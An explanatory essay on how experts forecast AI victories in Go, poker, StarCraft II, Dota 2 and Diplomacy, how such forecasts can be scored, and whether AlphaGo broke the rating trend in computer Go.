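# Expert expectations for AI in Go, poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy, and what happened

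## The five games and how a forecast about them is judged

Between 2015 and 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) programs beat or matched strong human players at the board game Go, no-limit poker, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Researchers and players had often predicted how long such results would take or how hard they would be. The usual account of Go is that experts expected the victory about a decade later than it came. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls that experts in computer games thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years off when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, in March 2016. This account omits who the experts were, when they made their forecasts and what they would have counted as success, and the size of the gap between forecast and result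 depends on all three.

### What made each game hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround more territory than the other. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), a review of the field written before AlphaGo, attributes the game's difficulty for computers partly to its size. A Go player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 37 in chess, a game lasts around 300 turns, compared with 57, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷. Positions were also hard to evaluate. A chess program can look some moves ahead, stop, and estimate who is winning by counting the pieces. No such count works in Go, because a player with less territory may have the better strategic position, and a stone's value may become clear only hundreds of moves later. The best scoring formulas judged positions about as well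 as a beginner. From 2006, programmers partly overcame this with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by sampling many continuations and searching most where results look best, and programs reached strong amateur level.

Poker adds hidden cards. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips, each player holds two private cards and shared cards are dealt face up in stages. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, put the number of decision points above 10¹⁶⁰, close to the figure for Go; with fixed bet sizes it is just under 10¹⁴. Players have to infer their opponent's likely cards from the betting, but that betting depends on what the opponent infers in turn, so a program cannot analyse one situation in isolation as it can in Go. Because of this imperfect information, a game's size is a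 poor guide to its difficulty. Fixed-bet hold'em has fewer possible states than checkers, yet a program first won a game against the world checkers champion 17 years before one first won a meaningful match against poker professionals.

StarCraft II also has hidden information, and it is played in real time. Two players gather resources, put up buildings and raise armies, and the winner is whoever destroys all the other's buildings. The AI company DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released a version for researchers in 2017. The accompanying paper, *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), listed the obstacles: a player sees only part of the map, commands hundreds of units, picks from roughly 10⁸ possible actions, and may find out only thousands of frames later that an early choice of building was a mistake. The best bots of the time lost even to amateurs. Speed complicates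 any comparison with people, because a machine without a limit could click faster. Humans typically make 30 to 300 actions a minute, with professionals often spiking above 500.

Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy base. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues, who built the program OpenAI Five, counted about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, each a choice among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

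Diplomacy is a seven-player game without dice, played on a map of early twentieth-century Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's attack. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions per turn. Negotiation is the difficulty that sets Diplomacy apart from the other four games. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely in private before each turn and are not bound by their promises, while the no-press version allows no messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, stress that players have to build trust in a game that encourages them not to trust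 anyone.

### How a program learns by playing

Most of the programs in this history used reinforcement learning, training by trial and error guided by a reward such as winning. In StarCraft II, the simplest reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The program receives this reward only when the game ends, so training has to identify which of thousands of actions led to the result.

That takes far more games than any human opponent would play, so programs train in a simulator, which is software that runs a game exactly and faster than real time. Dota 2 fits this description only loosely. Berner and colleagues ran each training game at about half real-time speed because they could then run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. They gathered the necessary experience by running many games at once.

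In self-play, a program trains by playing many games against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%.

How far this can go depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play has a definite target, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Nobody beats such a player on average, whereas someone who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. A strategy's exploitability is the amount it would lose to the best possible reply. An equilibrium strategy is safe but doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. The random player,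 for example, only breaks even on average against someone who always picks rock.

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, certain self-play algorithms will find an unbeatable strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough model, and ignoring any disadvantage from the side a player is assigned. The guarantee doesn't hold in games where players need one another's help, and a program that has only played itself may develop habits that human allies find baffling. The same team had trained a program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, even without dialogue.

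### Measuring strength

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which anyone can compute the chance of one player beating another. If *d* is player B's rating minus player A's, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Suppose A's rating is 200 points higher, so *d* is −200. Then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. A should take about 76% of the points, with a draw counting as half. Plaat puts a chess beginner at around 800 and a professional at around 2400. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players they were calculated from, which matters for programs that have mostly played other programs.

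Go players have an older way to measure the gap in strength between two players, which is the number of handicap stones needed to make the contest even. The weaker player puts these stones on the board before play starts. Among amateurs, one stone corresponds to one rank. In 2014 a computer still received four stones against a professional, according to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post built around a WIRED article on computer Go.

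### What makes a forecast scorable

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run forecasting tournaments for years. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes how prominent pundits learn to sound daring while leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of their predictions, so that nobody can later mark them wrong. Tournaments require forecasters to give a date, a probability and a test for whether the forecast came true.

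Few remarks about these games can be fully scored as forecasts. In the WIRED article, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom was asked when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered "I think maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. His answer has a date and something close to a test, but no probability, so we can measure his error in years but can't tell whether a win after two years would have astonished him or only mildly surprised him. In the same article, the film-maker Will Lockhart called it an open question whether computers would ever reach that point. His remark says only that the problem was hard, so it can't be scored at all. Vinyals and colleagues described beating top StarCraft players as a "long-term objective", which can't be scored either.

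A professional player who expects to win a match next week has given a forecast with a date and a test. But the forecast is about one opponent, and the player often knows little about how much the program has improved. A wrong forecast of this kind is weak evidence about how researchers saw the pace of the field. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers comes nearer to Tetlock's standard because it asked for probabilities as well as dates.

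Where there are probabilities, the Brier score can grade them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say one forecaster gave a program a 30% chance of winning by a certain date, another gave it 70%, and the program won:

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

A lower Brier score is better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. Skill can only be measured by averaging over many questions, and five games don't provide many. The questions also weren't independent, because some of the same laboratories and methods were involved in several of the games.

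### One professional, the best player, or anyone at all

Forecasters who predict the same date can have different victories in mind. "Beating humans at Go" might mean beating one professional, beating the best player in the world, or being unbeatable. AlphaGo won its first match against a professional in 2015 and beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in 2017. Choosing one of these matches rather than the other as the test shifts a forecast's error by nearly two years.

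A short match is also weak evidence of who is better. With the 200-point gap from before, the weaker player has a 24% chance in each game but still wins a best-of-three about one time in seven (3 × 0.24² − 2 × 0.24³ ≈ 0.145), if the games are independent and none is drawn. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, therefore does not treat Ke Jie's defeat in a three-game match as proof that AlphaGo was the stronger player, and argues instead from a later version, which beat the one Ke Jie faced in 89 of 100 games. If the earlier version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one should win more than half. This is reasonable, though it depends, as Elo ratings do, on strength against one opponent carrying over to another.

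The proper test of whether a program is unbeatable is its exploitability, meaning how much it would lose on average to a perfect opponent. Match victories cannot prove that a program is unbeatable, because a strategy that beats it may exist that no one has found. Researchers have computed exploitability for fixed-bet hold'em. Their program Cepheus, announced in 2015, would lose slightly less than a thousandth of a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand to a perfect opponent. Someone who played perfectly against it for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind.

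No-limit hold'em is too large for the same calculation, but a method that needs less computation gives a lower bound on the losses. Moravčík and colleagues applied it to four programs, including top entrants in the 2016 computer poker competition, and found that each could be beaten by more than three big blinds a hand, four times what a player loses by folding every time.

The word "unbeatable" hardly applies in Diplomacy, because the other six players can combine against whoever is ahead, and Paquette and colleagues note that they commonly do. A claim of human-level play therefore has to rest on average scores over many games against many people.

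## What individual experts predicted about Go before AlphaGo

AlphaGo won its first match against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015. Most of the surviving earlier predictions are remarks to journalists, forum posts, a bet and one show of hands. The predicted dates span about eighty years, and some of the most quoted came from people who had never worked on a Go program.

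### Guesses from the 1990s

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. People then tended to name Go or Othello as games where humans still led, and a program beat the Othello champion that August. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". If the test is AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, his estimate was at least 81 years too long. But Hut worked outside the field and said only that it "may" take that long. Journalists repeat his remark because it is so extreme, which makes it a poor guide to what people in general believed in 1997.

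The Foresight Exchange, an online betting game in which people traded on future events, provided a better guide that same summer. One of its claims was that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. On 20 August 1997, Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, put the current odds at about 60%. If AlphaGo's defeat of the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017 settles the claim, the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned. Odds of 60% also imply that the bettors' median estimate was before 2020. Finney took the odds as a sign that the event was not likely soon, which was also correct. This is one price on one question, and perhaps only a handful of people were trading, but a reasonable date was available in the same year that Hut talked about a century.

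David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had a better record than most forecasters of computer games. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997. He also correctly predicted that no program would win a Go match against a professional by 1994. From then on he told people that programs would not reach world-champion level at Go until about 2035, which was 19 years too late.

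Levy explained the error in a February 2016 HuffPost column, *The Games Computers Play*. He had chosen a late date partly because of the number of possible moves, and partly because strong Go players often cannot explain why one position is better than another, and say only that the stones have "better shape". He did not see how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from the experts. Strong players do have this difficulty, but it mattered little because AlphaGo learned from records of games, so nobody had to put the knowledge into words. The column deserves some caution because it is Levy's own account of his forecasts, including the successful ones, but he did concede the point before AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol.

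### The bet between Darren Cook and John Tromp

Not everyone in the 1990s was too pessimistic. In 1997 the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan, or shodan, the level of a strong club player. John Tromp, a computer scientist who was then a Dutch 1 kyu, one rank below 1 dan, thought the answers too hopeful. According to computer-go.info, a site that follows computer Go events, Tromp wondered whether people would make "such optimistic estimates" with $1,000 at stake, and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted the bet.

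Cook waited until the last four days of December 2010 for the match, which he and Tromp had scheduled for up to seven games in London. In a forum poll, *The Shodan Go Bet*, 22 of 36 voters backed Tromp and seven backed the computer. Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go four games to none.

Tromp may not have faced the best available opponent. The program Zen had reached 3 dan on KGS, an online server where people and programs play rated games, but Zen's author had said it would not take part. A server rating overstates how well a program will do against a prepared opponent, since most opponents on KGS met Zen only once or twice. Tromp did play Zen in January 2012 and lost three games to one. The programmer Chris Ball, who was about as strong as Tromp, described the rematch in a blog post that Leitl forwarded to a mailing list (*Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, 2012). Ball had not expected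 a computer to beat players of that level any time soon.

Tromp's forecast, made 14 years ahead, was right by about 13 months, and it might have failed if Cook had been able to use Zen. The bet would have paid the same whether the event came one year or fifty years after the deadline, so Tromp's win shows that he was right to expect it after the deadline, but not that he knew how close it would be. The bet also suggests that in 1997 at least some people close to computer Go expected progress too early, which is evidence against the idea that experts always expected it too late.

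### Feng-hsiung Hsu had the date but not the method

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of Deep Blue, came closest on the date. In October 2007 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* that a machine of world-champion level "can be built within 10 years". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years later, and beat Ke Jie about five months before the 10 years were up.

Hsu based the number on a plan to repeat what had worked in chess, a brute-force search of every line of play to a fixed depth. Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. With about 200 choices per turn, the same depth in Go gives 200¹², or roughly 4 × 10²⁷, lines of play. Hsu proposed to reduce this with two techniques. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as it is clear that another is better, which reduces the effective number of choices to about its square root. Null-move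 pruning checks whether a player would still be doing well after passing, and if so stops searching that line early. Hsu thought that the two together would reduce 200 choices to about the fourth root of 200. The total is then 200³, or 8 million, while a chess program with 38 choices and only alpha-beta pruning faces 38⁶, about 3 billion. By this estimate, the search tree for Go was no bigger than the one Deep Blue had already handled.

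The remaining problem was evaluation. To count territory, a program must know which stones the opponent could capture. Hsu estimated that working this out would mean searching between a thousand and a million further positions for each evaluation, provided the machine stored the results of local fights and reused them. Hsu expected faster hardware to make up for this, with a factor of 100 from putting a better Deep Blue on a single chip, another 100 from running 480 such chips together, and another 100 from ten more years of progress in chips. Together these would make the machine a million times faster than Deep Blue.

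Go programmers criticized the article within days on a mailing list where Shriver (2007) had posted a link to it, in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*. Several had already tried null-move pruning. Erik van der Werf reported that it made the search much smaller but the program consistently weaker. Magnus Persson's program searched deeper with it but played no better. The likely reason, according to Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, was that threats in Go can take a long time to mature, and a search that stops early misses them. Eric Boesch pointed to a chess-style Go program that a leading chess programmer had helped to write. He estimated that it was about 600 Elo points behind the best programs on the small 9 × 9 board, which corresponds to an expected score of about 3% against them.

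They objected even more to Hsu's view of Monte Carlo methods, which had recently transformed play on the small board. His hunch was that they "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans on the full board. One list member, Chris Fant, replied that Hsu had lost credibility by saying this. Don Dailey called Monte Carlo the most likely way forward, and David Fotland, the author of Many Faces of Go, expected such programs to improve much faster than traditional ones because they made good use of extra computing power. Steve Uurtamo agreed with Hsu and saw no evidence that Monte Carlo would ever reach that level.

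AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by neural networks, so Dailey and Fotland were right about the method. Neither gave a date, and Dailey doubted that anyone could know whether a program would beat the top human in their lifetimes.

Hsu's forecast was right about the date. But Hsu derived the date from an argument about pruning and chips, and the programmers' experiments suggest that one step of that argument was false. AlphaGo did not test Hsu's claim about brute force. Anyone who had relied on the article to judge progress would have followed chip speeds and ignored Monte Carlo search, and so would have missed most of the warning signs. It seems fair to credit Hsu with the broader judgement that a serious engineering effort on much faster hardware could beat the best players sooner than the game's reputation suggested.

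When a round-number forecast proves right, that is also partly luck. Hsu's own article opens with the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and was off by thirty years.

### The show of hands at the Turing centenary

In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery held a celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday. During a panel there, Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, was the first to be asked when computers would beat people at Go.

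In reply, Thompson warned the audience about optimism by telling a story from a computer chess championship held around 1980. Someone had asked the participants when a program would beat the world champion. Thompson had answered 2011, and he described everyone else's answers as wildly optimistic. Deep Blue won in 1997, 14 years earlier than he had predicted.

The moderator then polled the audience, counting down from about 90 years to 10 in steps of ten. A fair number of people raised their hands at ten. One man raised his hand for less than ten, and people laughed. He said that progress on problems such as analysing facial expressions made him believe computers would succeed at Go too. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later.

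The video of the panel is too ambiguous to show that the world's best computer scientists all got Go wrong. Some people in the audience seem to have understood "ten years" as "about ten years" and others as "within ten years". Under the second reading, someone who expected the result in seven years would raise a hand at ten, and might then take "less than ten" to mean much sooner. Someone who raised a hand at 90 could have meant only that it would happen within 90 years, which was correct. Counting downwards makes the problem worse, because people who are unsure can commit early to a high number.

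Thompson had also just told a story that showed everyone which mistake to avoid, and fear of embarrassment in front of famous colleagues may have affected their answers. Many in the audience never raised a hand. Nobody recorded which hands belonged to award winners, and many of the winners were known for work in fields such as cryptography and computer networks, which gave them no special knowledge of Go. We can conclude only that hardly anyone there was willing to publicly predict a date less than ten years away.

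### What players and programmers expected from 2011 to 2015

People who followed Go programs had more evidence to judge by. In March 2012, three months before the centenary, Zen beat the top professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes Takemiya as saying he had "no idea that computer go had come this far".

That month the mathematician Ingo Althöfer asked the members of a Go forum when professionals would start taking handicap stones from programs (Althofer, in *Provocative Question*). A player called Laman predicted that a program would first beat a professional in an even game in about ten years, which was about six years too late. Another, RBerenguel, thought that a professional might need a handicap in about five years, but that a top player with one would "probably never" lose. A third, gowan, said solid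 professional strength would need a new approach, because Monte Carlo programs did not really understand the game. Althöfer added that several programmers had told him a year or two earlier that the Monte Carlo method would soon hit a limit. He had believed them but was no longer sure.

A year before, an anonymous amateur player, palapiku, called the programs' progress "stunning" in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a thread started by yoyoma, and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. That guess was about five years too late, but it was more accurate than Levy's.

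These players could also be too optimistic. In a poll that closed in April 2012, in the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold a steady 7-dan rank on the server within two years. By January 2016, an experimental version of Zen had held that rank only briefly. The voters had seen programs gain about a rank a year and assumed this would continue, but progress slowed. This slowdown probably made longer-range forecasts from 2013 and 2014 more cautious.

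Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), three researchers with long experience of game programs, described the state of the field in the July issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. They had worked on Fuego, which beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on the small board in 2009. They rated the best programs on the full board as strong amateurs, said that progress had been slower over the past few years, and believed that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. They gave no date, so their prediction can't be scored. They thought success would come from Monte Carlo search combined with a little knowledge of Go. Programs meant to learn any game from its rules, including by playing against themselves, had not yet proved effective, they wrote, though AlphaGo's training later relied partly on self-play.

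Coulom's prediction of "maybe ten years" dates from May 2014, and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about eight years before that time was up. Alan Levinovitz, who wrote the WIRED article, thought even ten years might prove too optimistic. He also reported that almost all programmers expected computers to win eventually, while many Go players doubted it. Under the excerpt in *The Mystery of Go*, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. Lamb named two of AlphaGo's main ingredients, but expected the approach not to match the best existing programs.

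Michael Bowling gave the shortest timeline of any specialist. In early 2015, just after his group announced the poker program Cepheus, he predicted superhuman Go within five years, or by early 2020. He was right, but it is unclear whether he expected it in one year or in five. The forecast is also second-hand. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reported it from a conference conversation a year later, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

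Around the same time, posters in another forum thread, *Go and AI*, puzzled over an announcement that Go would be a solved problem "in Artificial Intelligence terms" by about 2016. One doubted that this could mean a machine beating all humans.

### Where the "decade" came from

The table gives the error in each prediction that names a date or a limit. It compares claims about the best players with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, and claims about beating a professional with AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in October 2015.

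| Who | When | Claim | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or longer | At least 81 years too late |
| David Levy, chess player and forecaster | From 1994 | World-champion level about 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue designer | 2007 | Champion-level machine possible within 10 years | None |
| palapiku, forum member | 2011 | Better than humans in maybe 10 years | About 5 years too late |
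| Laman, forum member | March 2012 | Even-game win over a professional in about 10 years | About 6 years too late |
| One man at the Turing centenary | June 2012 | Less than 10 years | None |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | Win without a handicap in maybe 10 years | About 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, poker researcher | Early 2015 | Superhuman in 5 years at most | None |

Measured against Ke Jie's defeat instead, the errors for Hut, Levy and palapiku shrink by a little over a year. Four of the eight people gave a figure of ten years, in 2007, 2011, 2012 and 2014, and their errors grow in that order from zero to eight years. Ten years seems to have been a stock way of saying "not soon", and how accurate each forecast looks now depends largely on when it was made.

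The claim that experts as a group had expected another decade appeared in print almost as soon as DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. On 28 January 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", but did not say how many years they had expected it to take. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go in the next decade. Conn went further and wrote that "most AI researchers" had expected close to ten years to pass before a program beat some of the best players. Conn cited no survey, and explained the belief by the huge number of possible moves. AlphaGo had also not yet beaten one of the best players. In the same article, the computer scientist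 Stuart Russell pointed out that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

Coulom's remark had already changed in a similar way. In a summary of the WIRED article, Big Think wrote that "experts predict" at least ten more years of human dominance. The summary turned one programmer into several experts, replaced his "maybe" with "at least", and left out his dislike of making predictions. In March 2016 Elon Musk said that many experts in the field had thought AI was ten years away from such a win, again without naming any. Later versions vary, and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) says everyone expected "a few more years".

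Between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, Brundage objected to the claim. He knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of computer Go, and thought that those who spoke of a long wait were relying on cherry-picked opinions. He contrasted Coulom's guess with Bowling's estimate of five years and with a recollection by Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games. Champandard recalled that specialists at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a company like Google could speed up progress with a concerted effort. Brundage also pointed to numerical extrapolations that had come closer than Coulom's guess.

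Brundage was not neutral, since he had argued on Twitter before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic. A conversation and a remembered meeting are also no more systematic than the evidence he was criticising. But he was right that there was no poll, and it was up to the people who repeated the claim to show what "most" researchers thought. Champandard's recollection helps explain Coulom's error. Before AlphaGo, one or two people with modest hardware wrote many of the strongest programs, and ten years may have been a sensible guess if that continued. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the problem and gave them far more computing power than any earlier Go project had reported using.

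The record shows only that a leading Go programmer was too pessimistic by about eight years, several well-informed amateurs were by five or six years, and at least one specialist in games was not too pessimistic.

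## What rating trends in Go implied, and whether AlphaGo broke them

A forecaster in 2012 could have ignored expert opinion, plotted the results of Go programs over time, and extended the line to the level of the best humans. The predicted date depends heavily on which results are included and when the plot starts.

### The record up to 2012

The program Zen has the clearest rating history from those years, because it played constantly on the KGS server. Chris Ball's blog post about John Tromp's rematch, *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), lists Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, a rise of four ranks in three years. A program reached 6 dan in March 2012, but one poster in the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* would not count it, because the program played at a very fast time setting that suited computers.

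Ball's readers disagreed about how KGS ranks translated into playing strength. A commenter called tasuki estimated that Zen would be about European 3 dan in a slow tournament, arguing that people make silly mistakes when they play fast and programs don't. Ball objected that a version of Zen playing slower games also held 5 dan, but accepted the lower estimate as reasonable after a second commenter, ranked 388th in Europe, agreed with it. Zen's true strength was therefore uncertain by about two ranks, though its rate of improvement was clearer because the same bias presumably applied every year.

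Handicap games against professionals are a second measure. In 2009, the program MoGo beat Chou Chun-hsun, a professional of the top grade, 9 dan, with a seven-stone handicap. According to the match list on computer-go.info, Zen then beat a 4-dan professional with six stones in 2010, a 6-dan professional with five in August 2011, and the 9-dan Takemiya Masaki with five and then four in March 2012. Against 9-dan professionals, the handicap had fallen by three stones in three years.

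These opponents had different grades, so comparing the games requires a common scale. Nick Wedd, who compiled the match list, built one for computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Wedd counted one amateur rank as one handicap stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone. A 1-dan professional then equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan, and a 9-dan professional equals an amateur 9 dan. A handicap of *n* stones counts as *n* − ½. Zen's win over Takemiya with four stones therefore puts it at about

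9 − (4 − ½) = 5.5 dan

Wedd acknowledged several weaknesses in the data. The programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster, the humans' ranks came from several rating systems that differ considerably, and a "leading" program may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of its day. Opponents could also learn a program's habits. In 1998 the Go researcher Martin Müller gave Many Faces of Go 29 handicap stones and still won by six points (Müller 2015, *Computer Go Research*). A year earlier, the program Handtalk had beaten trainee professionals with only 11 handicap stones. Wedd thought this problem mattered less from 2008, because Monte Carlo programs choose moves partly at random, so an opponent cannot rely on them to repeat a blunder.

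Grace (2013) collected most of the available data in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The program Zen's rating on the KGS server rose by close to one rank a year. Prize matches against trainee professionals, which ran until 2000, showed slightly slower and less steady progress. The lowest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it did not change for three years. For the 1980s, Grace had little more than estimates from people in the field. One of them, the programmer David Fotland, warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments.

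### Extending the line from 2012

On Wedd's scale, Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya leaves a gap of 3.5 stones. That is probably too small. It rests on very few games, and a 6-dan professional beat Zen at the same handicap three months later. Takemiya was also past his best, so the top player in the world was further away. A cautious forecaster might have put the gap at just under five stones. At one stone a year,

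2012.2 + 3.5 ÷ 1 ≈ 2015.7

2012.2 + 5 ÷ 1 ≈ 2017.2

The first date is September 2015 and the second is March 2017. AlphaGo played Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie between October 2015 and May 2017. Simple arithmetic on data that was public three and a half years before the first match would have predicted the timing better than nearly all the experts did.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of the Go program Aya, extended the rating trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, according to Miles Brundage's account in early 2016. The predicted date of 2015 was up to a year too early if the test is Lee Sedol's defeat, and about two years too early if it is Ke Jie's. Feng-hsiung Hsu's ten-year forecast of 2007 was about as accurate, but he based it on a plan for a machine that nobody built, while Yamashita used the results of existing programs.

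These results make a straight-line extrapolation look more reliable than it was. Several of Wedd's explanations for the programs' progress applied only some of the time. Faster processors, for example, did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the search methods of the time could not use the extra speed, but they helped again once Monte Carlo tree search arrived. The rate of one stone a year was an average over faster and slower periods, and a slower period was beginning in 2012.

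### The stall from 2012 to 2015

Three years after Takemiya's defeat, programs still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a top professional. In March 2015 the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun beat Crazy Stone at three stones and lost to another program, DolBaram, at four. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone by three games to one in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015, playing without a handicap and under nearly the same conditions both times. The highest KGS rank either program had reached was still 6 dan when DeepMind wrote up AlphaGo.

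In a conference talk shortly before the Fan Hui match, Müller said that programs sometimes beat professionals with a four-stone handicap but lost with three. The day before the talk, a 9-dan and a 1-dan professional had each beaten Zen while giving it four stones. Müller thought the gap to the best humans was "still large". He did not predict when a program would beat a top player, but quoted the games researcher Simon Lucas, who expected it in less than ten years. He also warned that such a match might never take place, and mentioned shogi and Chinese chess.

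A forecaster who redid the calculation in September 2015 would have found the same gap as three and a half years earlier, in 2012. They would also have had to choose a rate of progress. The long-run average was still not far from a stone a year, but the handicap at which a program could beat a 9-dan professional had fallen from seven stones in 2009 to four in 2015, or half a stone a year. The table shows what each choice implies. Its third row uses Wedd's scale to measure the gain from the program Goliath's 17-stone win over a trainee professional in 1991 to Zen's win over Takemiya, which was 16 stones in just over 20 years.

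| Forecast made in | Pace assumed | Date if the gap is 3.5 stones | Date if the gap is 5 stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 1.3 stones a year (Zen on KGS, 2009–2012) | Late 2014 | Late 2015 |
| March 2012 | 1 stone a year (Grace's average) | September 2015 | March 2017 |
| March 2012 | 0.8 stones a year (1991–2012) | Mid-2016 | Mid-2018 |
| September 2015 | 1 stone a year (Grace's average) | Early 2019 | Late 2020 |
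| September 2015 | 0.5 stones a year (2009–2015) | Late 2022 | Late 2025 |

The dates run from 2014 to 2025, and none of these choices is unreasonable. The forecasts from 2012 were more accurate than those from 2015, partly by luck, even though a forecaster in 2015 had more data. Extending the 2012 trend meant assuming small yearly gains, but ratings barely rose for three years and then made a very large jump. The date in the last row is also close to Rémi Coulom's 2014 estimate of "maybe ten years". Coulom may have judged the recent trend correctly and been wrong only in expecting it to continue.

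### How far AlphaGo was above the line

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo had come at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took this as a sign that AI ability can jump suddenly, and has kept to that view. In a later passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he conceded that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, but maintained that it "broke trends on Go performance".

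Yudkowsky credited the decade figure to AlphaGo's developers, but they had not measured a trend. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote that people had previously thought AlphaGo's feat was "at least a decade away". They cited two works from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of at least a decade would have been correct, and the WIRED article with Coulom's guess.

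The AI Impacts page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) calls an advance a discontinuity if it is well above an extrapolation of past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, admits that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgement.

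Silver and colleagues provide the numbers for this. They ran a tournament between programs and rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3140 Elo, against 1929 for Crazy Stone, the best of the rest. They equate one KGS rank with roughly 230 points, so the gap is

(3140 − 1929) ÷ 230 ≈ 5.3 ranks

That jump equals about five years of progress at Grace's rate of one stone a year, and more than ten at the 2009 to 2015 rate of half a stone a year. Yudkowsky's figure of a decade is therefore defensible, but only if we take the slower recent rate as the trend.

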